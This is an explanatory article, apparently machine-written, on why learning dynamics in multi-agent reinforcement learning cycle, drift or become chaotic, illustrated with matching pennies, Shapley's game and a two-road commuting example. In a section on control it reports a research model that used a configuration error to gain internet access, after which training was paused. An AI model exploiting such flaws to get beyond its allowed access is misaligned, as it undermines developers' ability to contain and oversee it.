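# Large-scale multi-agent reinforcement learning: why its game dynamics are unstable and hard to control

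## What changes when many learning agents share an environment?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is machine learning in which two or more agents act in one environment and at least some of them learn from reward. An agent here is a program that takes in observations and outputs actions. Examples are the controller of a warehouse robot, a player in a video game, and a language model that can run commands on a computer. The field combines reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent improves by trial and error, with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) surveys applications including traffic control, communication networks, internet marketing and multiplayer games. The central difficulty is that the agents learn at the same time, so each one adapts to others whose behaviour is still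 changing.

The subject is relevant in 2026 because leading laboratories now train language models alongside other agents. OpenAI sometimes trains models this way and gives them tools to message each other, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to assign work to as many as 100 subagents.

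### Learning with one agent

At each step, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves from one state to another, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. The goal of training is a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less. For instance, a discount factor γ of 0.9 multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every step of delay.

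Policy-gradient methods change the network's weights directly. The training program lets the agent act for a while, records which actions it took and what return followed, and then shifts the weights a little so that actions that did well become more probable relative to those that did badly. In symbols, the direction of the shift is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\right]$$

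Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected return, π for the policy, and Q(s,a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s. The logarithm term gives the direction in which changing the weights makes the action more likely, and Q sets how far to move the weights in that direction.

Q-learning instead estimates Q and has the agent pick the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

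With one agent, this procedure has a convergence guarantee. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward, and those probabilities never change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that the procedure works because the exact version of the update is a contraction, so every full pass over the states multiplies the largest error in the estimates by at most γ. With γ at 0.9, fifty passes leave at most about half a percent of the original error. Q-learning replaces the exact update with samples and still converges to the correct values, provided that its step sizes shrink suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee applies when the values are stored in a table. A neural network that approximates the table has no such general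 guarantee even when the agent is alone, so adding other agents removes a property that practical systems only partly had.

### Markov games

To put several agents into the model, take the Markov decision process and make two substitutions. The single action becomes a joint action, one component per agent, and the single reward becomes a list with one entry per agent. The result is a Markov game. It consists of

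- a set of agents 1 to n, and a set of states that they share;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), which gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
- a reward function for each agent, which may depend on everybody's actions;
- a discount factor and a distribution over starting states.

All the agents see the state and act at the same time, though a common extension gives each agent only a partial, private observation. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 as a "stochastic game", a name game theorists still use. Many machine-learning papers credit it instead to a 1994 paper by Michael Littman, but Stefano Albrecht's *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* corrects this.

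Much depends on how the agents' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one agent's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game, all agents receive the same reward, as when a fleet of robots is scored on the total number of parcels delivered. Mixed-motive games lie in between. In the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook example, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate.

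What counts as a solution depends on whether the agents' interests are opposed, shared or mixed. Shapley proved that a two-player zero-sum Markov game has a definite value, the return that one player can secure however well the other plays. A common-interest game has a best joint policy because all the agents maximise the same score. A mixed-motive game generally has neither. Defining the learning problem as each agent maximising its own return, as papers often do, is therefore not enough. Albrecht points out that nobody can check whether a policy achieves that goal without knowing the other agents' policies.

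The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. At least one always exists in a Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions and a discount factor below 1. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) traces this result to work from 1964. But the result does not imply that agents that start elsewhere and learn by trial and error will reach an equilibrium.

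We learn very little from a report that an algorithm "converged to an equilibrium", because a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose two cars have to travel together, and each earns +1 if they choose the same lane and −1 if they don't. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. In a third equilibrium, each car picks a lane by coin flip. Either lane is then worth 0 on average against the other car, so neither car can gain by changing its policy. Each car earns an average of 0 in this equilibrium, compared with +1 in the other two. Garrido-Merchán points out that in repeated games with mixed motives, almost any payoff that gives each agent at least what it could secure alone is an equilibrium payoff if the agents are patient enough.

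### Non-stationarity

Now let one agent, call it i, learn as if it were alone. It sees the state s, takes an action, and sees which state comes next. The next state also depended on actions that agent i did not choose, so what it experiences is the true transition rule averaged over whatever the others were likely to do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

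The symbol a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i. On the right-hand side, T is the real rule of the environment and does not change. The weights in the average are the other agents' policies. Whenever another agent updates its policy, the weights change, and the rule that agent i faces generally changes too. The same averaging applies to agent i's reward. The environment one agent faces therefore changes because the others are learning, which is called non-stationarity. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2017) also use an older name for it, the "moving target problem", in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*.

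If the other policies stay fixed, the formula describes an ordinary Markov decision process, and Garrido-Merchán shows that the correspondence is exact. The best policy in that process is a best response to the others, and any single-agent method can look for it. The common shortcut of treating the other agents as part of the environment therefore works only while their policies stay fixed, which is not the case in a training run where every agent updates.

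The two cars make this concrete. Say the partner goes left with probability 0.9. Going left then earns +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise:

$$0.9 \times (+1) + 0.1 \times (-1) = +0.8$$

Going right is worth −0.8. Then the partner's policy shifts so that it goes left with probability 0.1, which makes left worth −0.8 and right +0.8. The first car's best action has flipped, even though the road, the payoffs and its own policy are unchanged. If choosing different lanes also separates the cars, the transition rule flips too, and the chance of ending up separated after going left rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

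The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a fixed environment, and this assumption fails when an agent's partners are also learning. The contraction still moves the estimates towards the correct values, but those values change with each partner's updates, and nothing in the proof limits how far or how often. More data alone does not help, because the data describe partners that have since changed.

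Stored experience becomes misleading for a related reason. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network for the estimates, relies on a replay buffer for stability. The buffer is a store of past transitions that the algorithm samples repeatedly. Suppose the first car has stored 1,000 rounds of going left, with an average reward of about +0.8, from the time when its partner mostly went left too. After the shift, each new round of going left averages −0.8, but the average over the whole store stays positive until the car has gone left roughly another 1,000 times, losing on most of them. By then the partner, which is also learning, may have changed its behavior again. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives this as a reason why ordinary replay can't be used unchanged with several learners.

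*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed two ways to handle outdated samples in replay. One reweights old samples so that obsolete ones count less, and the other attaches a "fingerprint" to each sample from which the network can infer its age. Both made replay usable with several agents in a task based on the video game StarCraft. Policy-gradient methods that learn only from fresh data avoid replaying old samples, but each update still fits the partners as they were when the data was collected.

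### Independent learning, centralised training and self-play

The simplest approach is independent learning, in which every agent runs a single-agent algorithm and ignores the fact that the others are learning. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) note in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, but often perform acceptably in practice. Lowe and colleagues got worse results with independent policy-gradient learners in their own experiments. Both findings are consistent with the theory, because the lack of a convergence guarantee doesn't mean that learning will fail, and how poorly the agents perform depends on the game.

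Centralised training is meant to remove some of the change that each agent sees in its environment as the others learn. In Lowe and colleagues' version, each agent has an actor network, which chooses actions from that agent's own observations, and a critic network, which estimates Q and helps to train the actor. The critic receives every agent's actions during training. After training, the critics are no longer needed, and each actor uses only local information. When the critic knows every action, the formula above no longer requires averaging over the other agents' actions, so the transition rule is T itself, which stays the same when the policies change.

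The centralised critic is only a partial solution, as Garrido-Merchán notes. The value of an action includes what happens on later steps, when the other agents will act on policies that are still changing. A difficulty remains even when there are no later steps, as in the car game. A critic that sees both lanes can learn the fixed payoffs of +1 for matching and −1 for not matching, but the car still has to pick a lane before it knows which one its partner will pick.

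Self-play trains an agent against current or past copies of itself. It is popular for competitive games because it supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, without human players. The opponent also changes every time the agent does, so self-play is non-stationary by design. Successive versions may improve, or they may only cycle through the same strategies.

Self-play also makes progress harder to measure. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy playing an exact copy of itself scores zero on average, however skilled it is. Scores against other opponents can also mislead. Garrido-Merchán works through a small two-state zero-sum game in which one agent earns 6.71 against a particular fixed opponent but could secure at most 4.74 against a perfect one. The higher score is due to the fixed opponent's mistakes. Returns during training depend on both policies, so they are a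 poor measure of either one alone.

### Learning dynamics and interaction dynamics

Everything so far has concerned learning dynamics, or how policies change from one training update to the next. Groups of agents can also behave in surprising ways without any training. Interaction dynamics are the ways agents with fixed weights influence one another while they run.

A test in the video game Minecraft gives an idea of the difference. *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and at Olam Labs gave what appear to have been 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a civilisation. The agents abandoned many of their ambitious early tasks after zombies attacked on the first night, and drifted into bureaucracy. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer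 operator" for a single piece of bone meal. The model had already been trained, so the test is evidence about how agents interact and doesn't show whether training them together would be stable.

An agent with a memory can adapt during a run even if its weights never change, but it still follows a fixed rule, unlike an agent whose weights are changing. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an opponent that always copies the other side's last move follows a fixed rule. If the state includes this opponent's next move, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with two states. With γ at 0.6, Garrido-Merchán finds that the best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, for a return of about 7.8, against 7.5 for cooperating throughout. Any opponent with a finite memory and a fixed rule can be handled the same way, by adding its memory to the state. If that memory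 is hidden, as it often would be, the agent has to infer it, which is harder, but the problem still doesn't change over time.

Real deployments can mix the two. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe what happens after a developer releases a finished system. Its weights may be fixed, but the people, institutions and other algorithms around it adapt to it, so the conditions it was trained for stop holding. They call this "endogenous non-stationarity". Theirs is a position paper with no experiments of its own, but the formula above also implies that the average one agent faces changes if anyone included in it learns, including the humans.

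### What "large-scale" and "control" can mean

"Large-scale" may refer to the number of agents, the amount of training, or the capability of the models. A system can be large in one of these senses but not in another. For example, two agents can train by playing each other billions of times, and thousands of copies of a finished model can run together with no further training.

Confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about causes. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave the multi-agent set-up less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest, as Understanding AI reports. Brown also did not know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because OpenAI had not run that expensive comparison. In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, the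 biggest gain came from going from one agent to ten. All of these figures describe agents at work and don't show how many agents learned together in training.

"Control" is used just as loosely. It can mean predicting where training will end, given the learning rule and the starting point, steering training toward an outcome the developer has chosen by changing the rewards, the opponents or the algorithm, or simply stopping it. A developer who cannot predict a run may still be able to steer it by checking often and making adjustments, and stopping a run requires neither prediction nor steering.

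OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause shows that the company can stop training after somebody notices a problem. Whether anyone could foresee where a run with many learners is heading depends on the learning dynamics.

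## Why can learning go round in circles instead of settling?

Two learners can cycle endlessly even when each adjusts only a single number. In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the other player, the mismatcher, gets the opposite. An opponent can exploit any predictable habit. If the matcher favours heads, for instance, the mismatcher does best to show tails every time. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each earns 0 on average.

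### Gradient steps in the simplest zero-sum game

Let x measure how far the mismatcher leans towards heads, from −1 (always tails) through 0 (a fair coin) to +1 (always heads), and let y measure the same for the matcher. The matcher's average payoff is then

$$f(x,y) = xy$$

The mismatcher changes x to make f smaller, and the matcher changes y to make it larger. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are

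$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Suppose both players lean towards heads. The matcher is winning and leans further, while the mismatcher shifts towards tails. Once the mismatcher favours tails, the matcher starts losing and shifts towards tails too. The mismatcher then moves back towards heads, the matcher follows, and the cycle repeats. The pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0, 0).

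It also moves away from it. In the squared distance from the equilibrium, the cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x^2+y^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², wherever the players start. With η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 steps, and the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps and about 145 in 1,000. Since x and y must stay between −1 and +1, a mismatcher that starts with a lean of 0.1 against a fair coin reaches the limit after about 470 steps.

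Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. The distance grows by about 37% per turn with η = 0.1 and by about 3% with η = 0.01. If the step size shrinks quickly enough during training, the distance levels off, but no step ever brings the players closer to the equilibrium. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is an exact circle.

### Replicator dynamics and recurrence

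The straight-line step might look like the culprit, because it ignores the fact that a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, respects that limit. The probability of each action grows in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the player's current average:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,\big[\,u_i - \bar{u}\,\big]$$

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i, uᵢ is its payoff against the opponent's current policy, and ū is the player's average payoff. The model matters for machine learning because a basic form of reinforcement learning reduces to these equations when each update is very small (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002, *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*).

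The cycling persists in matching pennies under replicator dynamics. If the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, the product p(1−p)q(1−q) never changes. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and less everywhere else, so players who start elsewhere can't reach the equilibrium. For example, players who start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 have a product of 0.0225. They pass through (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) before returning to (0.9, 0.5), and both probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9.

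Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this behaviour occurs across a family of methods called "follow the regularised leader". Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned. It then chooses the policy that scores best on those totals minus a penalty, which discourages it from putting all its probability on one action. One choice of penalty gives replicator dynamics, and another gives a form of gradient ascent. In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties.

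The proof combines two facts. The first is that a small cloud of starting points, each with slightly different running totals, keeps its volume as it moves, because how fast a player's totals change depends on the opponent's policy and not on the player's own. The cloud can stretch and bend, but it can't shrink to a point, as it would if all the paths were converging. The second is that a conserved quantity like the product above keeps the differences between the totals bounded. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that motion with both properties keeps returning close to where it started.

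The theorem applies to learning in continuous time and assumes that the equilibrium uses every action. If the equilibria leave out some actions, the learners gradually drop those actions and cycle among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that learning settles only when the game has a single equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. Zero-sum games that reward bluffing or surprise usually have no such equilibrium.

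### Why finite steps drift to the edge

Real algorithms update in separate steps. The step-by-step counterpart of replicator dynamics is multiplicative weights, which multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ε × its payoff) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Some researchers had expected the two to behave alike. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (2018), showed that they do not, using the quantity

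$$H = -\sum_i \sum_j x^*_{ij}\,\ln x_{ij}$$

In this formula, xᵢⱼ is player i's current probability for action j, and the starred version is its equilibrium probability. Replicator dynamics keeps H constant. Under multiplicative weights with a constant step size, H rises at every step, without limit, unless the players are exactly at equilibrium. That can only happen if some probability approaches zero, so play drifts towards the boundary of the strategy space, where at least one action is almost never played.

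As in the gradient example, a straight step along a closed curve ends slightly outside it, and these errors add up because they all point outwards. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the players' log-odds of heads follow almost exactly the update for x and y above, with ε in place of η. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved that a wider family of methods moves away from equilibrium, even when the players use different or decreasing step sizes.

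An action that an agent has almost stopped playing may come back. Cheung proved this for two-player zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium that uses every action. If the step size is small enough, the probabilities of at least two actions repeatedly fall below any given level, however low, and then recover above a fixed one. A snapshot of training in which an agent almost never plays paper in rock-paper-scissors is therefore poor evidence that it has permanently stopped playing paper.

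A little exploration can stop these zero-sum cycles, however. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* that a continuous-time version of Q-learning settles at any positive rate of exploration when each agent plays two-player zero-sum games against its neighbours.

### Shapley's cycle

Cycles in other games can be much harder to remove. The classic example uses fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the opponent will play each action as often as it has in the past, and picks the best response. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) credits Julia Robinson with the 1951 proof that under fictitious play, the players' average payoffs converge to the value of the game in two-player zero-sum games. But in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a three-action game that is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play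 never reaches the equilibrium.

The game, as *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) sets it out, has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player earns 1 by matching the column player's action, and the column player earns 1 by choosing the action one ahead of the row player's. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each of the three actions a third of the time.

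When both players start on action 1, the column player earns nothing and eventually switches to 2. The row player follows to 2, the column player moves on to 3, and so on through six pairs of actions until both are back at 1. Each pair is played for longer than the one before, because a player responds to the whole history and needs enough new evidence to outweigh it. These runs grow exponentially, so the latest one always makes up a sizeable share of the history, and the long-run frequencies of the actions keep swinging too.

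These players earn more as a pair by cycling than they would at equilibrium. The cycle never visits the three cells where both get 0, so they earn a total of 1 in every round, compared with an average of 2/3 at equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) notes a similar result for a three-player game devised by James Jordan, where, with some choices of payoffs, replicator dynamics leads to a cycle with much better outcomes than the equilibrium.

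Shapley's cycle also attracts nearby paths. In matching pennies, every starting point has its own loop under replicator dynamics, and a small nudge moves the players to another loop. In Shapley's game, paths that start near the equilibrium spiral away from it and end up on the same six-sided cycle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* describes this as surprisingly robust. Replicator dynamics also goes to a six-step cycle in this game. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reproduced the growing runs from Shapley's starting point and proposed random starting points as a remedy. But if the equilibrium repels nearby paths, a random start close to it does little to prevent cycling.

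### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Learning can also be chaotic, even with two players who have three actions each. Chaotic motion is deterministic, but unlike in a cycle, tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-run prediction fails. Sato and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics in rock-paper-scissors, changed only so that a tie gives the first player a payoff of ε and the second player −ε. The game is still zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is still to choose each action a third of the time.

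The second player always started with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The first started with 50% rock and a small probability of paper, which the researchers varied. For each starting point, they estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical paths separate. A clearly positive value indicates chaos.

| First player's starting probability of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
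|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors (ε = 0), the true exponents are exactly zero, so the first column shows roughly how large the numerical error is. An exponent of 0.049 means a small gap doubles about every 14 units of time. One small loop around the equilibrium takes about 11 units.

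With ε at 0.25, changing the starting probability from 3% to 4% turned a chaotic path into a regular one. Sato and colleagues found chaotic and regular paths so finely interwoven that nobody can predict which type an arbitrary start will produce.

They also argued that we should expect chaos from capable learners. If an opponent's learning follows a regular cycle, a player that can extrapolate will exploit it, and the cycle won't last. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach an equilibrium or become chaotic. Their simulations don't test this, because neither simulated player tries to forecast the other.

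Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, later proved that multiplicative weights is chaotic in the space of the players' accumulated payoffs, even in matching pennies. With step size ε, the time for a small gap between two paths to double is at most proportional to 1/ε². Near the equilibrium, this is about 140 steps for ε = 0.1 and about 14,000 for ε = 0.01. However, this sense of chaos is broad enough to include the simple outward spiral from the start of this section, which also separates neighbouring paths exponentially. The simulations of Sato and colleagues are more striking evidence because their paths separate while staying inside a bounded region.

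Some forecasts are possible even when learning is chaotic. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) fitted a model to the ε = 0.25 game from limited data. Individual paths of the model and the true system drifted apart, but cross-sections of the regions they visited were almost indistinguishable. A developer with such a model could know the range of policies that training will pass through without knowing which one it will reach at a given time.

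### Why a game may have nothing to descend

When a single network trains on a single loss, sufficiently small gradient steps reduce that loss, so it can't return to an earlier value while the network is still improving. When the players circle in matching pennies, each always moves in the direction that improves its own payoff, yet both return to where they started. No quantity can play the role of the loss here by falling throughout the loop, because it would have to be lower at the end than at the start, and those are the same point.

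Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, traced this to the game's second derivatives. Give each player a loss to minimise, and list the gradient of each player's loss with respect to its own parameters. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how every entry in this list changes with every parameter. (Balduzzi and colleagues call it the game's Hessian, while their follow-up, *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), uses "Jacobian".) In matching pennies the losses are xy and −xy, the list is (y, −x), and the matrix is

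$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part, which is unchanged when rows and columns swap, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign:

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J + J^{\top}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J - J^{\top})$$

The antisymmetric part of the matrix produces rotation. With a single smooth loss, this part is always zero, because differentiating by x and then by y gives the same result as the reverse order. With several losses, the entry for how x affects y's gradient and the entry for how y affects x's gradient come from different functions, so they need not be equal. In matching pennies they are negatives of each other, so the whole matrix is antisymmetric.

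The effect is visible in one player's loss. In continuous time, the mismatcher's loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(xy) = -y^2 + x^2$$

The first term is the improvement from the mismatcher's own learning, and the second is the damage from the matcher's. Whenever x is larger than y in magnitude, the damage exceeds the improvement, and the mismatcher's results get worse even though its own learning is working as designed. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that there is no general way to measure progress without a single objective.

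If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. All the players are in effect descending one shared function, so gradient descent settles. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game a Hamiltonian game. It has a conserved quantity, much like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. Most games have both parts, and the outcome depends on their relative strength and on the step size.

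Adding a small penalty of 0.05x² to the mismatcher's loss and 0.05y² to the matcher's pulls both players towards a fair coin. Gradient descent on the penalties alone would converge for any step size below 20, but the rotation lowers that limit to about 0.2. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the need for very small steps as a second problem, separate from cycling, because training that does converge may be too slow to be practical.

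Opposed interests don't always produce rotation. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a zero-sum game with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²), in which neither player's gradient depends on the other's parameter, so nothing rotates. They also note that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player who receives whatever makes the total zero, so the zero-sum label is not very informative once there are more than two players. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) explains that one generally can't divide a game into a potential game plus a Hamiltonian game, even though its Jacobian matrix can be split into symmetric and antisymmetric parts at every point. The Jacobian is useful for predicting what happens near a given set of policies, but less reliable for predicting where a long run will go.

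### The average policy and the current policy

Over a full circle in matching pennies, x and y both average exactly 0, their equilibrium values, although the players never settle there. Many results that papers call "convergence to equilibrium" are about such averages.

Guarantees about average play usually rest on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned on average by always playing the action that was best in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that the regret of their continuous-time learners shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whatever the opponents do. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game have vanishing regret, their average policies approach equilibrium. But the same learners cycle for ever, so low regret is not evidence that learning has settled. Even the average is less certain when the step size is constant, because the standard analysis then only keeps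 regret to roughly the size of the step, as Cheung notes.

Outside zero-sum games, vanishing regret guarantees only that the average of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint actions from which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. This set can be large, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

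The average may be all that matters for the players' earnings during training. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) observe that chaos in rock-paper-scissors does not lower the players' average payoff, unlike the chaos they found in large populations with closely aligned interests. Even in rock-paper-scissors, though, payoffs on individual steps vary more than at equilibrium. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose positions swing between extremes but are moderate on average.

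Developers normally release the weights from one moment in training, so a deployed system plays the policy from that moment, not the average over the cycle. Suppose training in matching pennies stops when the matcher is showing heads 90% of the time. An opponent that always shows tails wins nine rounds in ten and gains an average of 0.8 per round. This is the policy's exploitability, the most an opponent can gain against it per round. The average policy shows heads half the time and has an exploitability of 0.

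Averaging the weights of many saved networks generally doesn't produce a network with their average behavior. A developer could instead keep the saved versions and pick one at random for each round of matching pennies. This reproduces the average behavior as long as the opponent can't tell which version it is facing. But safety testers then have to examine many policies, some of them quite extreme, instead of one.

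### From small games to neural networks

The theorems about recurrence and drift treat a policy as a short list of probabilities. A neural policy has millions or billions of weights, learns from noisy samples, and may be playing a game with no equilibrium it can reach. Daskalakis's lecture slides *Game Theory & Machine Learning* (2023) give a simple example of such a game. Two players each choose a number between −1 and 1. One wants the numbers far apart, and the other wants them close together. Whatever numbers they choose, at least one of them would prefer to switch. The game does have an equilibrium if players can choose at random, but a learner that outputs a single number can't do that.

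The Jacobian argument does apply to neural networks, because it needs only losses that are smooth in the weights. The clearest practical evidence comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images or other data and a second is trained to tell them from real examples. Daskalakis describes gradient descent against gradient descent as "cyclic or chaotic" in practice, and says that getting a good solution from it is a hard engineering problem. In a basic GAN test, Balduzzi and colleagues found that ordinary simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while a version with a correction for rotation converged quickly. This is fairly good evidence that rotation was a large part of the trouble in that test.

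But these networks generate data rather than act in an environment, so the evidence for policies trained by reinforcement learning is indirect. The newer theory is indirect too, because *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* studies games written as payoff tables, and Bielawski and colleagues study a population choosing between two options. For a neural policy, a more direct check is to play saved versions against one another. If the latest version beats the middle one and the middle one beats the earliest, but the earliest beats the latest, then training has gone round in a circle at least in part, even if every version beat the opponent it was trained against.

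## Does adding agents make the dynamics less stable?

The cycles in matching pennies come from opposed interests. Adding agents can also destabilise learning in a game where no agent is trying to beat another, because many agents responding to the same information can all overcorrect at once. Commuting is the standard example.

### Overshooting on two roads

Suppose N drivers travel to work each day on one of two identical roads, and each driver on a road adds half a minute to everyone's journey on that road. If x is the share of drivers on the first road, the journey takes Nx/2 minutes on the first road and N(1−x)/2 minutes on the second. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each road.

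Every evening, all the drivers compare the two journey times and update their probabilities of taking each road with multiplicative weights. Each minute counts as a payoff of −1, and the step size is the learning rate η. If everyone starts with the same probabilities, the next day's share is

$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{\,a(x-b)}}$$

Here b is the equilibrium share, which is 1/2 for equal roads, and a = ηN measures how strongly the whole population reacts to an imbalance. Adding drivers increases a even if each driver is as cautious as before.

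To find out whether a small imbalance dies away, take the log-odds of x, which is ln(x/(1−x)). Each update subtracts a(x−b) from it. Near the equilibrium, a small change in x changes the log-odds by 1/(b(1−b)) times as much. If the share is off by a small amount d today, tomorrow it will therefore be off by

$$d' = \big[\,1 - a\,b(1-b)\,\big]\,d$$

The expression in brackets is the slope of the update at the equilibrium. When the slope is between −1 and 0, the drivers overshoot the equilibrium by less each day, and when it is below −1, they overshoot by more. The equilibrium therefore becomes unstable once a exceeds 2/(b(1−b)), which is 8 for two equal roads.

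With η = 0.5, a is N/2, and the results are as follows.

| Drivers | a | Slope | Long-run share on the first road | Average journey (minutes) | Journey at equilibrium (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −0.25 | settles at 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | −1.5 | alternates between 86% and 14% | 7.5 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | −4 | alternates between 99% and 1% | 19.7 | 10 |

The share starts at 60% in both cases. With 10 drivers, it goes to 48%, 51% and then 50%. With 20 drivers, it goes to 36%, 70%, 24% and 81%, and keeps swinging.

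Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, derived the same slope and threshold by treating the drivers as a continuous flow of total size N. For N separate drivers who update on expected journey times, N−1 replaces N in this example, because a driver's own car adds half a minute whichever road it takes. The dynamics are still stable with 10 drivers and unstable with 20.

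The average share over time is always exactly b, whether or not learning settles. But with 20 drivers, the learners average 7.5 minutes, while a driver who picked one road and never changed would average 5. Chotibut and colleagues show that a driver's long-run regret equals N times the variance of the share, so regret stays high here even though the average policy looks perfect.

Adding drivers destabilizes this game only by making their combined step larger. It is a potential game, so infinitely small updates would always settle. For equal roads, the limit is 8/η drivers, where η is the learning rate. That is 16 drivers at a learning rate of 0.5 and 800 at 0.01. Halving the learning rate whenever the number of drivers doubles keeps a and the stability unchanged, as does widening the roads in proportion to the traffic. A learning rate that is safe for ten agents may be too high for 20, but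 20 agents may still be able to learn together at a lower rate.

### From a two-step cycle to chaos

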